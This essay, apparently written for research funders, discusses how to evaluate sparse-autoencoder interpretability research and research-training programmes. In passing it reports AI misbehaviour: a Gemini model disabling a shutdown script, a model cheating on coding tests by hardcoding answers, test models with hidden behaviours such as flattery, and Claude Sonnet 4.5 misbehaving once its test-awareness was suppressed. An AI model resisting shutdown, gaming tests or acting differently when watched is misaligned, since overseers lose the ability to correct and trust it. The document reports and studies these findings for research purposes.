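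Realist evaluators mostly look for mechanisms in people's responses, so they rely heavily on interviews. Interviews with interpretability researchers would show which techniques they trust, but finding out whether the techniques work requires experiments. Those experiments can be far better than anything available to a fellowship evaluator, because a researcher can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

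The configuration form carries over to technical claims, but the usual methods of realist evaluation don't. Writing a claim as a configuration is still useful because the promoter then has to say which models and tasks it covers and what else could explain a success. The evaluator should then read the experiments.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders make a good example because researchers invested heavily in them and then tested them hard. When a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers, called a "direction".

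A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to separate these patterns. Its first half turns the activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half uses z to rebuild a copy of the activations, x̂. In one common version, training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries in z)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. A passage of text is usually about only a few things, so researchers hope that each entry, or *feature*, will stand for one of them. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to look at them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific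 papers. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot mention the bridge in every response.

The formula rewards a good copy made from few features. It doesn't directly reward finding the concepts the model uses, so researchers have to check whether the features match those concepts.

### Two configurations

A social configuration for this agenda might read:

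> Where researchers can download trained autoencoders and browse their features online, newcomers with little computing power find a question they can answer in weeks and a score they can improve. This leads them to take up the agenda and build on one another's work.

A technical one might read:

If a model stores concepts as separate directions, an autoencoder trained to reproduce the model's activations using only a few features at a time will learn features that match those concepts. Researchers can then use these features to detect or change a behaviour more reliably than with simpler methods.

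The mechanism in the second configuration is the pressure to use few features, acting on the way the model stores concepts, and it doesn't involve anyone's reasoning. In a rival configuration, this pressure only sorts activations into groups that are convenient for copying. Some of these groups would still have sensible labels, but simpler methods would do at least as well whenever researchers already knew what they were looking for.

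### Google DeepMind's negative results

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had released its own free autoencoders, Gemma Scope, for the company's Gemma 2 models. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported on using autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests came with "jailbreaks", wording that tricks a model into complying. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. They thought a detector that relied on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

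They compared it with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single-feature detector could not fit even the training prompts. One with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

Two further experiments helped to explain the gap. Extra training on chat data improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations did much worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the copy loses information about harmful intent.

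Smith and colleagues decided to do less research on improving autoencoders. They did not think autoencoders useless, but suspected that the field had over-invested in them. They stressed that other negative results had also influenced them. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple classifiers across 113 datasets, including when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that vanished once they had found a strong, simple method for comparison.

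The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. But these researchers had helped build the agenda and wanted the technique to succeed, so any bias was probably in its favor.

### Replies from the defenders

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the harmful-request experiment tested the wrong thing. According to Marks, even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because a classifier that depends on few concepts may not generalise better. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. An autoencoder could then represent the model's concept accurately and still perform worse than a probe trained on the labels.

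These objections defend the claim about the mechanism better than the claim about the outcome. Features might match the model's concepts without helping anyone detect harmful requests, and a funder who wants a detector should still choose the probe. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have been content if the autoencoder had done only slightly worse than the probe. He took the wide gap to mean that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept, or that the model had no such concept.

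Peng and colleagues changed the context instead. They argue that autoencoders work poorly for detecting or changing a known concept but well for discovering new ones. A probe, for example, can detect whether a text mentions dogs, but it can't list what makes people click on a headline. The distinction fits the earlier results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, so it needed new tests.

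Marks had a third context in mind, in which researchers know what they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolate it. His team had used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still believed the method could solve harder versions.

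Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, contested another negative result. In a benchmark where researchers try to make a model mention a given concept, autoencoders had done worse than fine-tuning and much worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and adjusted each feature's strength separately. The autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, though prompting remained better. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result shows what an autoencoder can do when it has a good feature for a concept, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find one.

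### Tests of discovery

*AuditBench* was a fairer test of discovery. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised the success rate to 58 per cent.

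One exception was a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, on which the agent succeeded once in 16 runs without the autoencoder and eight times with it. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case out of many, so luck may explain part of the difference, but features about AI governance led the agent to ask the right questions. The agent did better still with three other tools, succeeding 14 or 15 times.

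The failures are also informative, because they show that the technique's results depend on how the investigator uses the resource it supplies. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. That investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it would be worth giving the same features to a stronger model or an experienced human before attributing the failure to the autoencoder.

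Other experiments tested the mechanism directly, using artificial data in which researchers had planted the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. But Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an experiment in which one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent when it could use 20 features at a time, and 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. The mechanism evidently works under some conditions. Nobody knows how many features an autoencoder should use at a time for a real language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

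By late 2026 a narrower technical claim had replaced the original one. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, advise people with a known target to start with a probe. They find autoencoders more compelling for discovery, or for comparing many questions using the same features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

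A newer technique may take over some of this work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words. Auditors using this tool found a test model's hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing its training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other means.

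### More papers about a weaker claim

The agenda kept attracting researchers and contributors while its technical claim was shrinking. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from more than ten organisations, lists what the field should work on. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features, was still adding autoencoders and inviting contributions in 2026.

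A funder who counted papers would have seen only the growth, because negative results and the replies to them are also papers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite studies from as late as September 2026, more than a year after DeepMind cut back. To see the technical claim weaken, the funder would have had to record what each paper compared the autoencoder with and which method performed better.

The growth doesn't prove the social configuration either. According to that configuration, people came because the tools made it easy to start, but they may have come for the prestige. One long-standing critic, commenting on DeepMind's change of direction, blamed the approach's dominance on the field's "genius worship culture". An evaluator could compare the topics newcomers chose before and after a tool's release. If the tools mattered, work should increase most on the models that have free autoencoders,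 especially among people outside the large companies.

The evidence that the work is cumulative is weaker. Lamsiyah and colleagues often could not tell why two studies disagreed, because the studies used different models, data and comparison methods. Such differences can make results hard to combine even when hundreds of people work on the same technique.

Quick feedback may even have delayed the bad news. Researchers could easily measure how well an autoencoder copied activations with a given number of features, and they kept improving that score. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says the team would have progressed faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. The team hadn't known how accurate a copy needed to be or what a more accurate one would make possible. Having a score to improve helped newcomers, but it also meant that experienced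 researchers could work for months without testing the claim that mattered.

This doesn't mean the money was wasted. The same post argues that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other safety problems. A funder could check this by finding out what people who worked on autoencoders in 2024 are doing now, and asking those who moved on which skills they still use.

### One case, a distant goal and changing models

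An agenda is a single case, which limits what anyone can conclude about the social claims. Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 without sparse autoencoders to see what the same researchers would have done instead, and comparing the agenda with another one means comparing different people, problems and funders. The technical claims are much easier to test, because each combination of model and task is a separate case. *AuditBench* includes 896 runs for each tool. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two tools would be about 2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for a fellowship with 120 fellows and 120 similar applicants. The true standard error is higher because runs on the same model resemble each other, but no fellowship could offer nearly as many tests.

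The result also depends on how broadly the evaluator defines the agenda. Anthropic's newer technique is a competitor if the agenda is sparse autoencoders, but a success if the agenda is interpretability. A funder should settle the definition before looking at the results, since afterwards it could always define the agenda broadly enough to include whatever worked.

The final outcome, safer advanced AI, is years away and will have many causes. By then the models, which are the context of every technical claim, will have changed too. *AuditBench* shows how much this can matter by comparing the same 14 behaviours in models with different training. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, five tools that look inside the model raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained such models more thoroughly not to confess, the same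 tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points.

New models can also create problems that older ones didn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could often tell it was being tested. When researchers altered its activations to suppress this awareness, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. According to Google DeepMind, the best method was a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it.

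Free tools can make this problem worse by tying researchers to the models the tools were made for. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen were still using Gemma 2, a model from 2024. That made their experiment small enough to run on a single computer, but it provides little evidence about how autoencoders would perform on the latest models.

### What a funder can judge now

Several intermediate outcomes are measurable within a year or two:

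| Outcome | What it tests | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The method does better than the simplest alternative on a practical task | Whether it is worth using | Both sides need the same data and similar effort |
| It recovers features that researchers planted | Whether the mechanism works | Real models may store concepts differently |
| Investigators who don't know the answer find hidden behaviours more often | Whether it helps discovery | Weak investigators may waste good evidence |
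| It works, unchanged, on a model released later | Whether the context is wider than one model | Researchers may adjust it until it works |
| A developer fixes something because of it | Whether anyone uses it | Another method might have found the fault as quickly |
| Researchers reuse each other's tests and comparison methods | Whether the work is cumulative | Citations alone don't show this |

The fifth outcome has already occurred with the newer technique. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the descriptions showed the model fixating on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts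 into English but not the responses.

Some people object to funders judging agendas this way. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a theory of change in advance, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if funders always compare interpretability with cheaper methods, the surviving work will be whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

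These are good reasons not to demand a practical benefit from every project. But a researcher seeking understanding can still make a prediction that might fail. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and predicted that a clearer prompt would solve the problem. When they told it that shutdown came first, it complied every time.

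## Deciding when a realist evaluation is worth its cost and how far its findings carry

Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence, the programme behind the "eye-opener" configuration, cost the UK's aid department £15.7 million between 2013 and 2017. Six organisations ran it in 12 countries in Africa and Asia. They trained and mentored civil servants and members of parliament, and helped governments write tools and guidelines for using evidence. Itad, a British consultancy, evaluated the programme while it ran. Punton and Vogel, who worked on the evaluation, report interviews with 567 people in six of the countries. The team selected these six to cover typical, favourable and difficult cases.

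If each interview took six hours to arrange, hold, write up and code, the interviews alone took about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Few research funders would pay for that, so it helps to know what the department got for its money.

### From 19 configurations to five

The team drew 19 configurations from published studies. It had 15 after the first year and 14 in the second, and it presented five in its final report, covering seven mechanisms. The department's interests guided the final selection. The team never wrote a configuration for how training gives people new skills. Punton and colleagues explain that this would have meant studying the psychology of learning, and that most people in the field already accept that skills alone don't change behaviour.

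The team kept the evidence in a spreadsheet and marked each outcome as observed, anticipated or implied. One interviewee said new recruits "don't have much to do yet", so a course during their induction came at the right time and they would use evidence in their jobs. The team marked that outcome as anticipated. If it had counted such forecasts as results, the programme would have looked very successful after one summer of interviews.

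The theory about "champions" changed most. The first version implied that a funder should look for committed senior officials before starting, while the last version implied that it should pay experts to help with a problem officials already recognise. An average rise in the use of evidence would have been consistent with both versions, and it wouldn't have shown that the department's own contracts were an obstacle.

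The outcome of one configuration also sometimes became the context of another. For example, a senior official might get new guidelines adopted, and if these had legal backing, everyone in the ministry might then be more likely to use evidence. Comparing trained and untrained officials in that ministry would have underestimated the programme's effect, since the guidelines affected both groups.

The department used the findings in its successor programme, which is good evidence that they were useful to the people who paid for them but weaker evidence that they were correct. To test whether they were correct, someone would have to compare flexible and inflexible projects in the successor programme.

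### What made it difficult

Punton and colleagues report that the first configurations "unravelled many times". The interviews were also awkward, because in some of the countries it is rude to contradict an expert, and officials whose programmes depend on foreign money have a reason to please an evaluator. In the first year, the team therefore asked people for examples instead of putting its theories to them directly. Often only a few people could be expected to know why a particular change had happened.

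The evaluators found individuals' contexts much easier to describe than power and politics, which they analysed properly only in the third year. They also needed to change their methods and interviewees as their theories changed, but aid agencies usually want a detailed work plan and budget at the start.

Itad's *Reality bites* (2020), which draws on several large realist evaluations, admits that the company's evaluators consistently underestimated how long it takes to revise theories and spent too much time on complicated configurations before they understood the programme. In 2018, Itad had concluded that the method is worth it if the situation suits it and the funder doesn't expect a simple verdict on "what works". Because Itad sells realist evaluations, its admissions about time are more persuasive than its endorsement of the method.

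### Matching the method to the decision

An evaluation is worth paying for if it could change a decision and the change would be worth more than the evaluation costs:

expected value of the evaluation = chance that it changes the decision × gain if it does

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a realist evaluation leads a funder to redesign a programme, and the new design would achieve 10 per cent more with the same money. For a $5 million fellowship, the evaluation is worth up to 0.2 × $500,000, or $100,000. For a $25,000 grant, it is worth $500, which would pay for a day's work at most.

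| Decision | Is a realist evaluation suitable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a fellowship in another country | Yes | The funder needs to know which local conditions the results depend on |
| Redesign a programme whose results differ between sites or cohorts | Yes | The differences let an evaluator test explanations against each other |
| Expand from 30 fellows to 120 | Yes, if growth would change something important, such as the mentors' time | The average for 30 fellows may not hold for 120 |
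| Renew or close a programme that must reach a set effect size | Only as an addition | The funder needs a comparison group or a lottery |
| Judge one small grant | No | A one-page record of predictions costs far less |
| Judge a programme that gave everyone the same conditions | Not alone | Nothing inside the programme shows which conditions mattered |

In the last case, the evaluator could look for the missing conditions in a similar programme elsewhere. The *Supplementary Guide* recommends the method for pilots and new initiatives. This makes sense because a funder planning a pilot can still choose sites that differ in the conditions it cares about.

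Realist evaluators seldom compare a programme's costs with its benefits. A funder choosing between two programmes will need that comparison too, however well the evaluators explain how each programme works.

### Ten interviews and a spreadsheet

Itad suggests using the realist approach for only one part of a programme when time or money is short. A small organisation could narrow the scope further by testing a single configuration against one rival.

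Imagine a fellowship with 30 places a year that is thinking of admitting more people who work remotely. A few already do, and they seem to finish fewer projects. The staff suspect this explanation:

> Where fellows share an office, they mention a problem to each other as soon as they get stuck, so they lose less time and finish their projects.

In the rival configuration, mentors simply give more time to fellows they see in person. The test might take nine working days:

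1. Write down both explanations, and what the fellowship would do if each were true (half a day).
2. Sort the last two cohorts by where they worked and how many hours their mentors gave them (two days).
3. Interview ten fellows. Most should be office fellows with busy mentors or remote fellows with attentive ones, because the two explanations disagree about these people. Ask each of them about the last time they got stuck, how long it lasted and who helped. Only then describe both explanations and ask which is closer (five days).
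4. Enter each episode in a spreadsheet, marking whether the person saw the outcome or only expects it (one day).
5. Compare the answers with the project records and decide (half a day).

If remote fellows with attentive mentors recovered quickly when they got stuck, the fellowship can expand and spend its money on mentors' time. If those fellows lost weeks while office fellows with busy mentors did not, the fellowship should find a substitute for the office before expanding. Ten interviews can't measure how much the office matters, but they can show that the staff's favourite explanation is wrong. Someone from outside the fellowship should conduct them, since fellows may be less candid with staff they hope will give them a reference.

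### Judging a finished evaluation

A funder may also want to use an evaluation that somebody else has done. The RAMESES II project produced standards for judging one, which Wong, Westhorp and colleagues (2017), in *Quality and reporting standards, resources, training materials and information for realist evaluation*, set out in versions for reviewers and for funders. The project team found 152 realist evaluations, analysed 37 of them and consulted a panel of 35 people. There are eight standards, and a reader grades an evaluation on each from "inadequate" to "excellent". In outline:

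| Standard | What a reader should find | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A question about how and why the programme works | The question needs only a description or a total |
| Causation | Mechanisms that produce outcomes in certain contexts | Activities appear as mechanisms, or contexts cause outcomes directly |
| Programme theory | A theory that the evaluators wrote early and revised | They describe a theory and never use it |
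| Design | A plan to test the most important parts of the theory | The plan has no clear connection with the theory |
| Data | Evidence on contexts, mechanisms and outcomes, including unintended ones | The methods could not have captured all three |
| People | Interviewees whose answers could test the theory | The evaluators took whoever was available |
| Analysis | Comparisons between groups that the theory says should differ | They split the results by age or sex without a reason |
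| Reporting | An explanation of why results differed | Separate lists, or only an average |

The choice of people is a good place to start reading, because Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found that evaluators rarely base it on their theory. A single study can get very different grades. The ARISE evaluators would probably get a good grade for data, because they recorded the brain drain as an unwanted outcome, but a worse one for people, because they interviewed nobody who could test their claim about research-intensive universities.

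The standards are lenient on two points that matter to a funder. An evaluation's design can be "adequate" even if the evaluators could not investigate any alternative explanation, since that is required only from "good" upwards. Evaluators have to consider how much the programme contributed to the outcome only at "excellent", and even then they may identify other likely causes instead. So a reader should also ask which rival explanation the evaluators tried hardest to confirm, and what would probably have happened without the programme.

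The standards rest on expert opinion and the team's experience. Wong and colleagues did not test whether findings from highly graded evaluations hold up better in new places. The grades still help spot a bad evaluation, and a funder can apply them before paying for an evaluation, for instance by asking bidders which parts of the theory they don't plan to test and why.

### Frameworks made of levels and indicators

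Most evaluators of research training never encounter these problems. King, Ottrey and colleagues (2026), in *The development and utility of frameworks designed to evaluate research capacity building*, searched for published frameworks that evaluators can use in health services and found nine, dating from 2005 to 2023. None lists realist evaluation among its foundations. Most list things to measure at each of several levels, such as the individual, the organisation and the health system.

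Cooke's 2005 framework, the most popular of the nine, crosses four levels with six principles and offers 92 example criteria. It is the only one that includes a measure of patients' quality of life. Evaluators can use it to find out where something changed. But if a hospital has gained trained staff and research posts, the framework doesn't show whether the training led to the posts or the posts attracted people who wanted training. Mutua and colleagues' table of contexts, mechanisms and outcomes for African universities had the same weakness.

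Other researchers had cited the nine frameworks nearly 900 times, but King and colleagues found only 37 evaluations in health settings that had used one, most of them only in part. In a typical example, a study of an Australian nutrition research team counted staff, students, grants and papers, and found growth. In an English study, most of the primary care teams in a research programme became better at research, but the evaluators warned that the programme might not be the only reason.

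The review suggests that a funder who asks for "a framework" will probably receive a list of indicators. These can supply the outcomes for a set of configurations, but someone still has to write the contexts and mechanisms. The review may have missed realist evaluations of research training, because King and colleagues would have left out a study that didn't use a ready-made framework, and an evaluator who uses realist methods may not need one.

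### Moving a configuration to a new programme

Punton and colleagues call configurations "portable" because a mechanism that operates in one place may also operate in another, though they add that somebody has to check that it does. Before applying a configuration elsewhere, the evaluator has to restate it as a middle-range theory, without the details of the original place.

For the Australian clinicians who met a research fellow, the theory might be that novices with protected time get more done when an experienced person regularly helps them divide the work into steps. A funder of alignment research could apply this to six-month grants for people changing careers, by adding a fortnightly meeting with an adviser. First it should check the context:

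- Are the grantees novices? Someone with a doctorate in machine learning may already know how to plan a project.
- Does anyone have the team leader's role? The Australian results seemed to depend on a boss who approved of research. An independent researcher has no boss to object, but also nobody who asks how the work is going.
- Do grantees already get this help elsewhere? An AI model can suggest next steps at any hour. If grantees use one for this, an adviser may add little, unless what helped was having to report to a person.

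If the answers are encouraging, the funder can try the meetings and check within two months whether grantees are clearer about their next steps. It should not expect the Australian success rate, because the weighted-average formula will give a different result for a different mix of people.

### When a finding expires

A configuration can also stop holding where evaluators first found it. Wong and colleagues point out that a programme may succeed to different degrees in the same context at different times. For instance, the British aid department merged into the Foreign Office in 2020, so anyone relying on the finding about its contracts should check how the new department writes its own.

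In alignment, the conditions behind a finding from 2023 may no longer hold, because AI now does a growing share of research work. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times and a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current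 acceleration.

This matters for any evaluation with a long follow-up. If a fellowship tracks its alumni for 18 months and the pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, models will improve in that time as much as they used to in 34 months, or in 25 months if the pace is 1.4 times the old one. The results will then describe a job market from when AI could do much less.

Even insiders can find it hard to tell when a context has changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A fellowship with five staff is unlikely to do better, so it should check its assumptions on fixed dates rather than wait until something seems wrong.

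Old evaluations will omit some of the conditions that matter most, because evaluators tend to notice a condition only when it changes. In 2023 nearly every junior researcher wrote and debugged their own experiments. No evaluator would have listed this as a context, since a condition that everyone shares can't explain why some fellows did better than others.

METR's assessment covers model development at one company, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. It doesn't show whom alignment organisations want to hire. Anthropic's hiring of its own fellows and Coefficient Giving's appeal for grantmakers also don't show how employers' requirements have changed since 2023. A funder could find this out in a few days by comparing old and new job advertisements from the same ten employers. It could also ask five hiring managers which tasks they now give to AI, and whom they hired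 in 2023 but would turn down today.

### What to retest first

A funder should start with the configurations whose context has probably changed and on which it spends the most:

| Configuration | What may have changed | First check | Result that would count against it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: supervision improves skill, and employers hire for it | AI may do the tasks that fellows learn | Ask employers what their last few junior recruits actually do | Fellows improve on a research task that allows AI tools, but employers hire them no more often |
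| Grant: money buys a researcher time | The researcher may be short of computing or good ideas, not hours | Ask grantees what held up their work on each of the last ten days | Grantees with more free hours get no more done |
| Fellowship: a selective place impresses employers | Many more people have one, and AI can polish any application | Count how many applicants for recent jobs had done a fellowship | Hiring managers grade CVs the same with the fellowship's name removed |
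| Grant: the money replaces another funder's | More funders now consider the same projects | Look up who paid for the projects the funder rejected | Rejected applicants find no money and give up |

The question about skill comes first because fellowships spend heavily on mentors and research managers, and because its answer is uncertain. If AI runs the experiments, three months of learning to run them may be worth little. But someone still has to choose the research question and notice when the results are wrong, and fellows may learn to do this best by working closely with a good researcher. MATS's 2024 alumni survey is too old to settle this.

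How much a place on a selective fellowship influences employers is also uncertain. It may count for less now that so many people have one, but employers who can no longer trust a well-written application may rely more on someone else's selection. The experiment with anonymous CVs would take only weeks, so there is little reason not to run it.

Evaluators can wait longer before rechecking the other configurations, because a mentor's trust in a fellow, a software engineer's fear of losing an income and a newcomer's doubts about research probably change more slowly than the work itself. The exception is the number of vacancies at mentors' organisations, which a fellowship that relies on contacts should count before every cohort.
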